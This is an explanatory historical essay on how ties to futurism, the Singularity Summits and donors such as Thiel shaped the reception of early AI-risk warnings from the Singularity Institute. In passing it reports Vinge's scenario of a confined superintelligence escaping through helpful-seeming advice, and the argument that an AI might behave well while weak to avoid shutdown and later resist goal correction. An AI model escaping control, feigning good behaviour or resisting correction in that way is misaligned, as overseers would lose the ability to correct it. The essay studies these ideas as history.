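# How Association with Futurism Shaped the Reception of Early AI-Risk Advocacy

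## What did "the singularity" mean, and who was warning about AI?

AI-risk advocacy is organised argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent one should start early. In the 2000s and early 2010s, most of it came from futurists, who wrote and organised around forecasts of radical technological change. Most of those forecasts were hopeful. People who warned that machines might wipe out humanity also expected machines to end disease and poverty, often in the same essay. Their best-known organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

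"The singularity" was the movement's central term. It meant a predicted break in history that machines smarter than people would bring about, but its users agreed on little else. The term covered three theories, about machines that design machines, the limits of prediction, and growth curves. A critic who had refuted one of these could easily believe they had refuted the others too.

### Good's intelligence explosion

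The oldest theory, about machines that design machines, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first one, then anything better than people can design is also better than the first one, a step that the philosopher Chalmers (2010) later made explicit in *The Singularity*. The improved machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would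 build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose that each improvement in a machine's ability to design makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), and the improvements eventually stop. One improvement yields two in all when *k* = 0.5, and ten when *k* = 0.9. Improvement continues until it reaches a physical limit only if *k* stays at 1 or above. Good's definition does not determine *k*, which may fall over time if the easy improvements come early and the later ones are far harder.

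Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. But he did not campaign against the technology. He opened the 1965 paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) is cheerful almost throughout. In it he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton, after which they would teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger one. He guessed that this would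 happen in 1978. His main worry was that rival machines might come into conflict, so he proposed a single machine under the control of the United Nations.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the break in history its usual name, "the singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and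 he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the idea, because it would make the future impossible to foresee. He reported that writers of careful science fiction increasingly felt they faced an opaque wall, because they could extrapolate gadgets but could not write the thoughts of characters much cleverer than themselves.

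Vinge also pursued the danger further than Good had. He named physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the worst. He rejected two remedies, confining the machine and building strict rules into it. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Eventually, he argued, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also led to escape. Strict rules would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought a ban would fail for a similar reason, since someone else would simply build the machine first.

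Vinge had less support for his predicted date than for his worry. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he admitted that if single neurons compute much more than most experts believed, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never come.

### Kurzweil's curves

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned what Vinge used as a rough guide into a system. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition is about the pace of change, with superhuman machines as one cause among several. Kurzweil used "singularitarian" for a person who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Others used the word for people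 who also work to bring the singularity about or to make it go well.

Kurzweil based his forecasts on extrapolation. He argued that most people expect the next fifty years to bring about as much change as the last fifty because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He held that the power of information technology doubles about every year and the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. On the book's website, Kurzweil answered the objection that nobody can predict inventions by comparing them to molecules in a gas. The path of one molecule is unpredictable, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very regular. In the same way, he argued, single projects fail or succeed by chance while the overall trend holds.

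Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its typed conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's, and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic behind the later date. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which puts all living people together at about 10²⁶. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so a year's production of computers would roughly equal humanity's combined brainpower. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would equal a billion times humanity's brainpower. Kurzweil judged that change deep enough to call it the singularity.

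The calculation is less reliable than its precision suggests. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every six months, so the date depends on Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself keeps increasing. AI Impacts could find no reason why a factor of a billion should mark the break rather than a factor of one. Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware was not enough. He expected the missing software to come from copying the brain's methods, since the resolution of brain scanners was also doubling every year, but he never showed that this understanding would arrive on the same schedule as the hardware. In a much later interview with Science Friday, he stood by both years.

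Kurzweil's book discusses dangers, including engineered viruses and hostile AI, but they are not its emphasis. For example, he quotes Good's paragraph on the last invention and stops just before the condition about control.

### Three schools under one name

By 2007, the meaning of "the singularity" was so confused that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had helped found the Singularity Institute, wrote a short guide to it. The guide (Yudkowsky, 2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

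| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than anything before it | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as smart as they are | Vinge |
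| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The strong claim of the explosion school is the condition *k* > 1 from Good's argument, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction. He held that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that no human can predict what a superhuman mind will do, and the explosion school holds that improvement must accelerate sharply once the designers run at the speed of transistors.

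A person can consistently hold one of these views and reject another. Chalmers, for example, thought that software was the main obstacle to AI, that hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive, and that human-level AI within three decades would be surprising. But he took Good's argument seriously and thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100.

Yudkowsky added a mocking fourth meaning, in which some crazy nerds believe that an unspecified huge nerd thing is about to happen, and it is all "geek religion". He said people reinvented this meaning after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. Vinge had heard the same joke, as "Rapture of the Nerds", from journalists and friends.

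### The argument for Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute's warning belongs to the intelligence-explosion school. Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. His earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* covers the subject at length. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) makes a much shorter case, based on five premises.

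1. People can in principle build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.
2. Such a machine could do AI research, so it might improve itself until it became a superintelligence, far beyond the best human minds in almost every field.
3. Its goals need not include human welfare, because intelligence does not bring good intentions with it.
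4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and people need the same energy and matter to live.
5. By the time anyone sees that the goals are wrong, the machine may be too capable for people to correct.

If all five hold, somebody has to work out how to give a machine the right goals before anybody builds it.

The danger in this picture is a machine's indifference to people. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction, since resentment of low status is a primate trait. Their machine harvests the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own, and people die of the side effects. It may behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down, and it would be unlikely to correct its goals later. Their example was that Gandhi does not want people to die, so he would refuse a pill that would make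 him want to kill them. They used this example to show that good goals could survive self-improvement, but the same reasoning makes a mistaken goal just as durable.

Critics attacked several of the premises. The premise about goals has held up fairly well. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". The premise about self-improvement is more open to doubt because it depends on *k*, whose value is unsettled. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that returns might diminish and argued that the pace would be high anyway, but they didn't claim to have measured it.

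None of the five premises includes a date or a growth rate, and they depend little on Kurzweil's ideas. All five could still hold if chips stopped improving tomorrow. AGI would still be possible in principle, because the human brain achieves general intelligence with components far slower than transistors. Self-improvement could still proceed through better programs on existing machines; Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent analysis, treats a software-only loop as a separate case. The premises about goals and resources have nothing to do with chips. Correction could still come too late, since that depends on how fast one system changes once it can do research. The Singularity Institute made a similar point in 2010, when it described AI as a software problem that needed new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors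 on a chip. Its paper added that cheap hardware would make matters worse, because if the insight came late, there would be plenty of machines on which to run many fast copies of the AI.

A curve can create urgency, because a donor who expects AGI in 2029 has a much better reason to give money in 2005 than one who thinks it may be two centuries off. Yudkowsky and colleagues had to argue for early work without a forecast. They said that nobody could confidently predict AGI within a few decades or rule it out, and that the stakes were very large.

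The separation had not always been so clear. In 1996 Yudkowsky himself argued from the growth of computing speed. If speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves computers, then the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. He predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and dropped both the estimate and the reasoning, as Chalmers records, but people who encountered his ideas in the 1990s had encountered them alongside this extrapolation.

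### Why hope and warning grew together

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing. Kurzweil's book is full of the hopes that go with this view. He wrote that people will outgrow their frail bodies and slow brains and live as long as they want. Warnings about extinction came out of the same milieu and share a starting point with these hopes. If intelligence is the source of technology, then a far greater intelligence could cure every disease, and it could also kill everyone. Good put both outcomes into one sentence in 1959. Vinge named extinction as a possibility, and in the same essay he imagined a universe filled with benevolent gods and confessed that he might wish to become one.

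Someone who regards superhuman machines as fantasy has no reason to long for them or fear them, and through the 2000s most academics ignored the idea. Chalmers observed that the discussion took place mainly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's own workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had kept scholars away. That left the worrying to people who already believed in radical change, most of whom had started out hopeful about it.

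The Singularity Institute's hopes for AI also shaped how it proposed to deal with the risks. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared these technologies without being a transhumanist, and in 2000 he called for regulating and restricting them. The institute replied that AI with the right goals could eradicate diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that these benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI would bring, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. It therefore set out to get such AI built safely, an approach that makes most sense to people who want the technology to exist.

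Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It researched Friendly AI, ran a programme for visiting fellows and held the annual Singularity Summits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford University in 2005. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a supporter of the Singularity Institute, says the Oxford group worked on various transhumanist topics and had a strong programme on machine intelligence and on existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

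## How were AI-risk organisations tied to futurism, and what did they gain?

In the 1990s, years before either had an institute, Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to the same online discussion group. The California-based Extropy Institute ran it for "extropians", the libertarian wing of transhumanism. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, extropians hoped to end disease, suffering and perhaps death, upload minds into supercomputers, and colonise the universe. They wanted artificial superintelligence as a means to these ends. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, which introduces two essays about the group, lists among its prominent members the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

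Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student in London and soon became an organiser. In a message headed *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) listed transhumanist groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston besides the Extropy Institute, and said he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan one for Britain. The plan grew, and three months later Bostrom (1998) introduced the World Transhumanist Association to the same mailing list in *Announcement*, with the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom wanted academic respectability from the start, but for transhumanism as a whole, of which a warning about AI was at most one part.

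Bostrom remained engaged with transhumanism after he reached Oxford. In 2005, the year the Future of Humanity Institute opened, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traced the movement back to an ancient human desire for new capacities. Anders Sandberg, another former member of the extropian group, joined the institute. James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire, funded it. He gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, a small part of it for Bostrom. According to institute lore retold in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Oxford liked to seat donors beside exciting academics at dinner, and Martin was enthralled when Bostrom talked earnestly about existential risk and transhumanism. The details are hazy after two decades, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point. But because Martin was a futurist himself, he was unlikely to object to Bostrom's transhumanism.

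### From building a superintelligence to fearing one

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence himself. On 1 January 2000 he posted a "Plan to Singularity" to the extropians and two other mailing lists, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and on 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an April 2001 announcement, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute would do this by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI beyond human level. He also reminded readers to attend a singularity interest group at that weekend's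 gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology.

The word "Friendly" was in use from the beginning, but Yudkowsky at first thought of friendliness as a kind of insurance. He supposed that if anything is truly right or wrong, a superintelligence would find out what. By his later account, he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he believed that if humanity survived, the singularity would follow and would be too smart to go wrong. He abandoned this belief in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admits with some embarrassment that his reason for doing so came out of a science fiction story he was trying to write.

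The story contained a physical effect that forced events towards a certain outcome without any mind behind it. Yudkowsky had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs organisms without foresight. With this third example, he saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. On this view, an AI combines a model that links actions to outcomes with a ranking of those outcomes. The machinery works equally well for any ranking and does not search for the right one. Yudkowsky then reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

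In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that his "childhood technophilia" finally broke. He then stopped planning to write code and began to say that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. This was awkward to say among people who hoped to build AGI, because they respected a working program or, failing that, a plan that needed only funding. He also gave up his earlier argument that a project that paused to work on safety would lose to one that did not. Yudkowsky wrote both essays about six years after the fact, and he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and that people who were present have already corrected him once.

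The institute changed more slowly than its founder. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, and presented at a life-extension conference in 2005. When it reworded its mission in 2007, it still aimed to develop AGI, though now of a "safe, stable, and self-modifying" kind. That September it made Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, its director of research, and in 2008 it helped start his OpenCog project. The mission statement did not put the theory of safe AI first or mention humanity's survival until 2010. So for most of the decade, outsiders who saw the institute as another group of enthusiasts trying to bring about the singularity were only partly mistaken.

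### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. In May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University with Kurzweil and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. The Summit ran every year until 2012, alternating between New York and San Francisco from 2009. In an invitation titled *The Singularity Summit 2007*, the institute's executive director explained that tickets cost only $50 because the institute wanted a large crowd and wider awareness of an important issue (Emerson, 2007). Two years later a weekend ticket cost $498, and more than 800 people still attended, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). For 2010 the organisers booked a ballroom with 1,100 seats, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a futurist non-profit.

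Most of what these audiences heard had little to do with the institute's warning. *The Singularity Wars* calls the Summit "always off-topic" for the institute, because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and even the institute's own people often talked about rationality or scientific method instead. The 2009 programme, which Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* lists alongside edited press reports, allows a rough check. It contains an introduction and 28 talks and conversations. Their titles, and press reports of some of them, suggest the following division.

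| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from advanced AI | 4 | Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (two talks); Yudkowsky on biases and giant risks; Chalmers on keeping artificial minds inside a simulated world |
| Forecasts and promotion of new technology, mostly hopeful | 12 | Kurzweil (two talks); Randal Koene on why people need brain emulation now; Aubrey de Grey on ageing; Brad Templeton on automated electric cars |
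| Other science and scholarship | 12 | Ned Seeman on DNA; Michael Nielsen on quantum computing; Robin Hanson on how society identifies experts |

One talk in seven was about risk. That count is generous, because it includes Chalmers's talk, in which he also recommended that people merge with the machines by replacing their neurons one by one. Someone else might also count Goertzel's talk on "beneficial" AGI and Thiel's on macroeconomics, in which he asked the audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. The scenarios included robots killing everyone and the singularity taking too long to happen. Adding both talks would raise the share to only about a fifth.

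The institute kept prominent places for its own message. Salamon spoke straight after the introduction, and Yudkowsky and Salamon come last in the listing. But Stuart Fox of Popular Science, in a report that Ross reproduces, wrote that Kurzweil was the man everyone had come to see. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), an American magazine, skipped the second day's opening talks, calling them "pretty peripheral to the Singularity".

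The institute's own people contributed to this drift, as did its guests. In *Singularity Summit 2010*, Anissimov (2010), the institute's media director, advertised the next event. The topics he listed included brain-computer interfaces, regenerative medicine and wearable computing, but not danger. He also promised that the Summit was "where Founders meet". *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Yudkowsky's own talk that year as "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism".

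The institute ran such a broad event partly for the credibility its guests brought. *The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit as the institute's main means of publicity: by agreeing to appear, well-known scientists and inventors implied that the institute was serious, even if they did not share its views. One supporter who commented on that history was delighted when the institute gave up the Summit, and found it bizarre that people who did not really agree with the institute had been given stage time. Relying on guests for credibility also invited the public to judge the institute by them, and the guest the public knew best was Kurzweil.

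### Who paid

The Summit roughly paid for itself. *SIAI* (2011), an outside reader's review of the institute's tax returns, puts the cost of the 2007 event at $101,577. Costs rose every year, but income from tickets and sponsors kept pace, and the event made a surplus in 2010. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, recorded a February 2011 conversation in which the institute's staff called the Summit slightly profitable. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the tax-return totals for the Summit's last three years.

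| Year | Revenue | Donations | Programme income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |

The reviewer found that all programme income up to that time came from the Summit. This income is counted before costs, so the Summit's 30% share of revenue in 2011 overstates what it contributed to research. Revenue in 2012 also includes $332,324 from asset sales. The institute relied on donations, most of which came from a few people.

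Thiel was the most important donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts from others, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisers. In 2007 he gave $125,000, and two other donors, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, gave $198,000 between them. In the year before the conversation with GiveWell, the institute raised between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between a third and a half. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000 in total. The reviewer of the tax returns had expected a broad base of small gifts from futurism enthusiasts and was surprised by how much the institute relied on large ones.

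The amounts were small for such an ambitious organisation, but they mattered a great deal to it. In early 2011 the institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and its president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000. Its visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, which the timeline attributes to a former contractor. The loss nearly equalled Thiel's entire 2007 gift. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered the theft, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer. Luke Muehlhauser, who also started as an intern, became executive director in November 2011 and began making the institute more professional.

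It is unclear from the accounts whether Thiel meant to support Friendly AI or the singularity in general. He helped found the Summit and spoke at it, so the wider subject evidently appealed to him, and GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky later doubted that either Thiel or Kurzweil shared the institute's views. Either way, the money paid for work on Friendly AI, which few other people were funding in 2006.

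### Kurzweil and Singularity University

Kurzweil served on the institute's board in varying capacities up to 2010. But a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had seen the minutes of board meetings wrote that, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of that time. The commenter thought Kurzweil had attended at most one meeting. The commenter joined later, so this account is second-hand, but if it is right, Kurzweil's seat is poor evidence that he agreed with the institute or influenced its research. Outsiders had no way of knowing this, and saw the world's most famous singularity forecaster on the institute's board and at the top of its conference programme.

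In 2008 Kurzweil became the driving force behind a separate organisation, Singularity University, which taught people about new technologies and encouraged them to use these for humanity's benefit. According to *The Singularity Wars*, the university and the institute had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity". The university dealt mainly with the next generation of technology, the kind of thing Yudkowsky called "technoyay", and spent little time even on Kurzweil's own idea of the singularity.

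That description comes from a supporter of the institute, and a commenter pointed out that the university would dispute it. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the acceleration itself, so an organisation that helps people contribute to it, or at least benefit from it, is doing singularity work. The objection is fair, and it shows why the shared name was so unhelpful to the institute. The university had as good a claim to the word and a more cheerful message. Some of its graduates began saying that they had been "at Singularity" last week. The two organisations never quarrelled over the name, and in December 2012 the university announced that it was buying the Summit.

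### Supporters, recruits and introductions

Futurists were a receptive audience for talk of superintelligence. Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by "shock level". He thought an idea one level beyond what listeners are used to makes them enthusiastic, two levels produce wild enthusiasm or disbelief, three frighten them, and four can get the speaker "burned at the stake". In February 2000 he started a mailing list called SL4, for "Shock Level Four". People who already expected to upload their minds were close enough to the top of this scale that a speaker could discuss superintelligence without first defending the subject.

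The reviewer of the institute's tax returns was one such listener. The reviewer belonged to Alcor, an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and began with a small pledge, then decided to give more after reading eight years of filings. The reviewer also believed that favourable coverage of the Summit would make the ideas less shocking to everyone else, so that experts who feared "social condemnation" would be more willing to help. The evidence for this was thin, because attendance figures and a list of magazine articles show that people had heard of the singularity, but not that experts had become less embarrassed by it.

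Some early supporters became major donors. Edwin Evans found the institute through its writings on AI. In the winter of 2010–11 he and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, matched other donations up to $125,000. Both have since given at least $500,000, and Evans went on to chair the board.

The futurist audience, though, supplied too few researchers, and by 2013 the institute was finding some of its best supporters through material that was not about the singularity. According to another comment on *The Singularity Wars*, writing about advanced technology did not attract enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore turned to essays on how to reason well, and in February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community blog on that subject. Many of the visiting fellows who came to the institute from 2009 onwards had discovered it through LessWrong. Staff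 and fellows were soon giving papers, such as Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", at academic conferences on computing and philosophy. In 2010 Yudkowsky also began a Harry Potter story with rationalist themes, and according to the *Timeline* at least four major donors of 2013 first encountered the institute through it.

Founders did meet at the Summit, as promised. In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke there on combining neuroscience and machine learning as a new approach to AGI, and Shane Legg spoke on measuring intelligence. They were setting up DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI. Around the time of the Summit they met Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. The Summit thus helped to finance an attempt to build AGI, which its organisers feared.

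Legg knew the institute's argument well. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he had objected to the plan of solving Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. He thought that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would build the first AGI.

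## How did journalists present the warnings?

Journalists who covered the singularity between 2008 and 2012 usually focused on Kurzweil and his hope of living forever. Most knew that some people feared advanced AI, but several prominent articles discussed the danger in only a sentence or a paragraph. Readers of these articles could learn that machines might one day turn on humanity without learning why anyone thought so.

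### IEEE Spectrum's special report

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. The magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, began his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, with the ancient longing to escape death. He presented singularitarians as people who expect to upload their consciousness into computers within a few decades. He explained that this is why the singularity is nicknamed "the rapture of the geeks", after the event in some Christian teaching in which God takes believers up to heaven.

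Zorpette described the intelligence explosion but expected it to lead to explosive economic growth. He gave danger one sentence in more than a thousand words, noting that science fiction writers had imagined plenty of scenarios in which people become the prey of clever machines. He knew that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", and he complained that the debate was too fixated on avoiding death, although his own introduction was mostly about that. He rejected Kurzweil's conclusion partly because "we all know it's wrong" and partly because the predicted dates were so convenient. He pointed out that a conscious computer 400 years from now is no use to someone obsessed with their own mortality. This is a reasonable suspicion to have about a promise of eternal life, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose an early date for human extinction.

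Of the nine contributions that Zorpette introduced, three dealt with consciousness or the mapping of the brain. Others covered economics, nanotechnology, semiconductors and the future of machine intelligence, and Vinge wrote the closing piece. By Zorpette's description, none was mainly about losing control of a machine. But a blogger who read the issue that month noted in Provocative Future's *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) that the sceptical authors scorned immortality, mind uploading and "uncontrollable runaway artificial intelligence". The blogger also thought all three were emotional distractions from the real issues. Readers therefore met the warning alongside immortality and could dismiss the two together.

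The science journalist John Horgan, who had written a book on how the mind resists explanation, argued in his essay that singularitarians underestimate the brain's complexity. According to Zorpette, Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi agreed that existing knowledge of how the brain produces consciousness "adds up to almost nothing". That is a problem for anyone who hopes to upload their mind before dying, but the Singularity Institute's five premises do not mention consciousness.

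In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, disputed the idea that technological change is accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen men walk on the moon "with little to come of it". He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, and noted that the chip industry itself expected Moore's law to run into physical limits.

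Nordmann also gave an example of careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected these interfaces to match the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored how hard a person must concentrate to send each bit, which Nordmann considered the real limit.

Nordmann then asked how singularitarians had "gotten away with it". He answered that research now crosses so many disciplines that even experts must take one another's claims on trust, and that people who need one another's cooperation have little incentive to challenge an outrageous claim. He alludes to danger only once, when he remarks that the idea is inexplicably popular with "doomsayers" as well as enthusiasts. One reader objected in the comments that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that Nordmann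 had barely touched on the real question of whether people could produce a self-improving AI.

Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, a post by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes at length an article in which the economist Robin Hanson described a bad outcome for people. Hanson expected engineers to scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. The economy would then double every month or even every week, and competition among the copies would push wages down to what a machine needs to keep running, far below what a person needs to live. In this scenario, people lose their livelihoods to cheap labour even if no machine escapes human control. Carr called the article his favourite in the issue and joked that the remaining humans would find work in online pornography.

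The report also included a who's who, compiled by Paul Wallich, that colour-coded people by how firmly they believed in the singularity. Bostrom, one of the few academics working on existential risk, was unhappy with his entry, which made him look like an impatient enthusiast. Wallich marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years, but correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Both could be true, since 30 years from 2008 is 2038, but someone who gave those odds was hardly a true believer. Wallich also wrote that Bostrom's central argument was that people would one day kick themselves for not having brought the singularity about sooner, a view Bostrom did not hold.

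In another table, well-known technologists and scholars gave dates for the singularity, and the psychologist Steven Pinker answered "never, ever". Asking for a date makes sense with Kurzweil, but the case for Friendly AI didn't include one. The magazine repeated the exercise in a 2017 special issue on artificial brains, and Crowder (2017), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found the answers just as varied. One expert thought computers would match the brain by 2029, and another said it would take "maybe many hundred years".

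The Singularity Institute included Horgan and Zorpette in that year's Summit despite their report. The Kurzweil Library's announcement, *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008*, lists both as speakers. Horgan debated Kurzweil there and later called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful".

### Newspapers, magazines and radio

The fear of losing control of AI reached the front page of the New York Times in July 2009 through AI researchers. John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) covered a private meeting of a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel's remit, published by AAAI, included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". Markoff wrote that the researchers generally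 discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. They worried more about criminals with speech synthesisers, robots that kill, and lost jobs.

Markoff gave Good's intelligence explosion one sentence and did not explain why the resulting machines might be dangerous. He used Bill Joy to represent fear of these machines and Kurzweil to represent hope. He mentioned Singularity University but not Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute. He also quoted Horvitz's remark that technologists "are replacing religion" with ideas that resemble the Rapture. Readers could conclude that sober scientists worried about drones, while worry about superintelligence was a kind of religious belief.

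The article was ridiculed despite its respectable source. A post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, by a computer scientist who knew several of the panel's members and thought them reasonable, compared the article to "a bad science fiction story". Those members were established AI researchers, so the Singularity Institute's associations cannot explain this comparison, at least.

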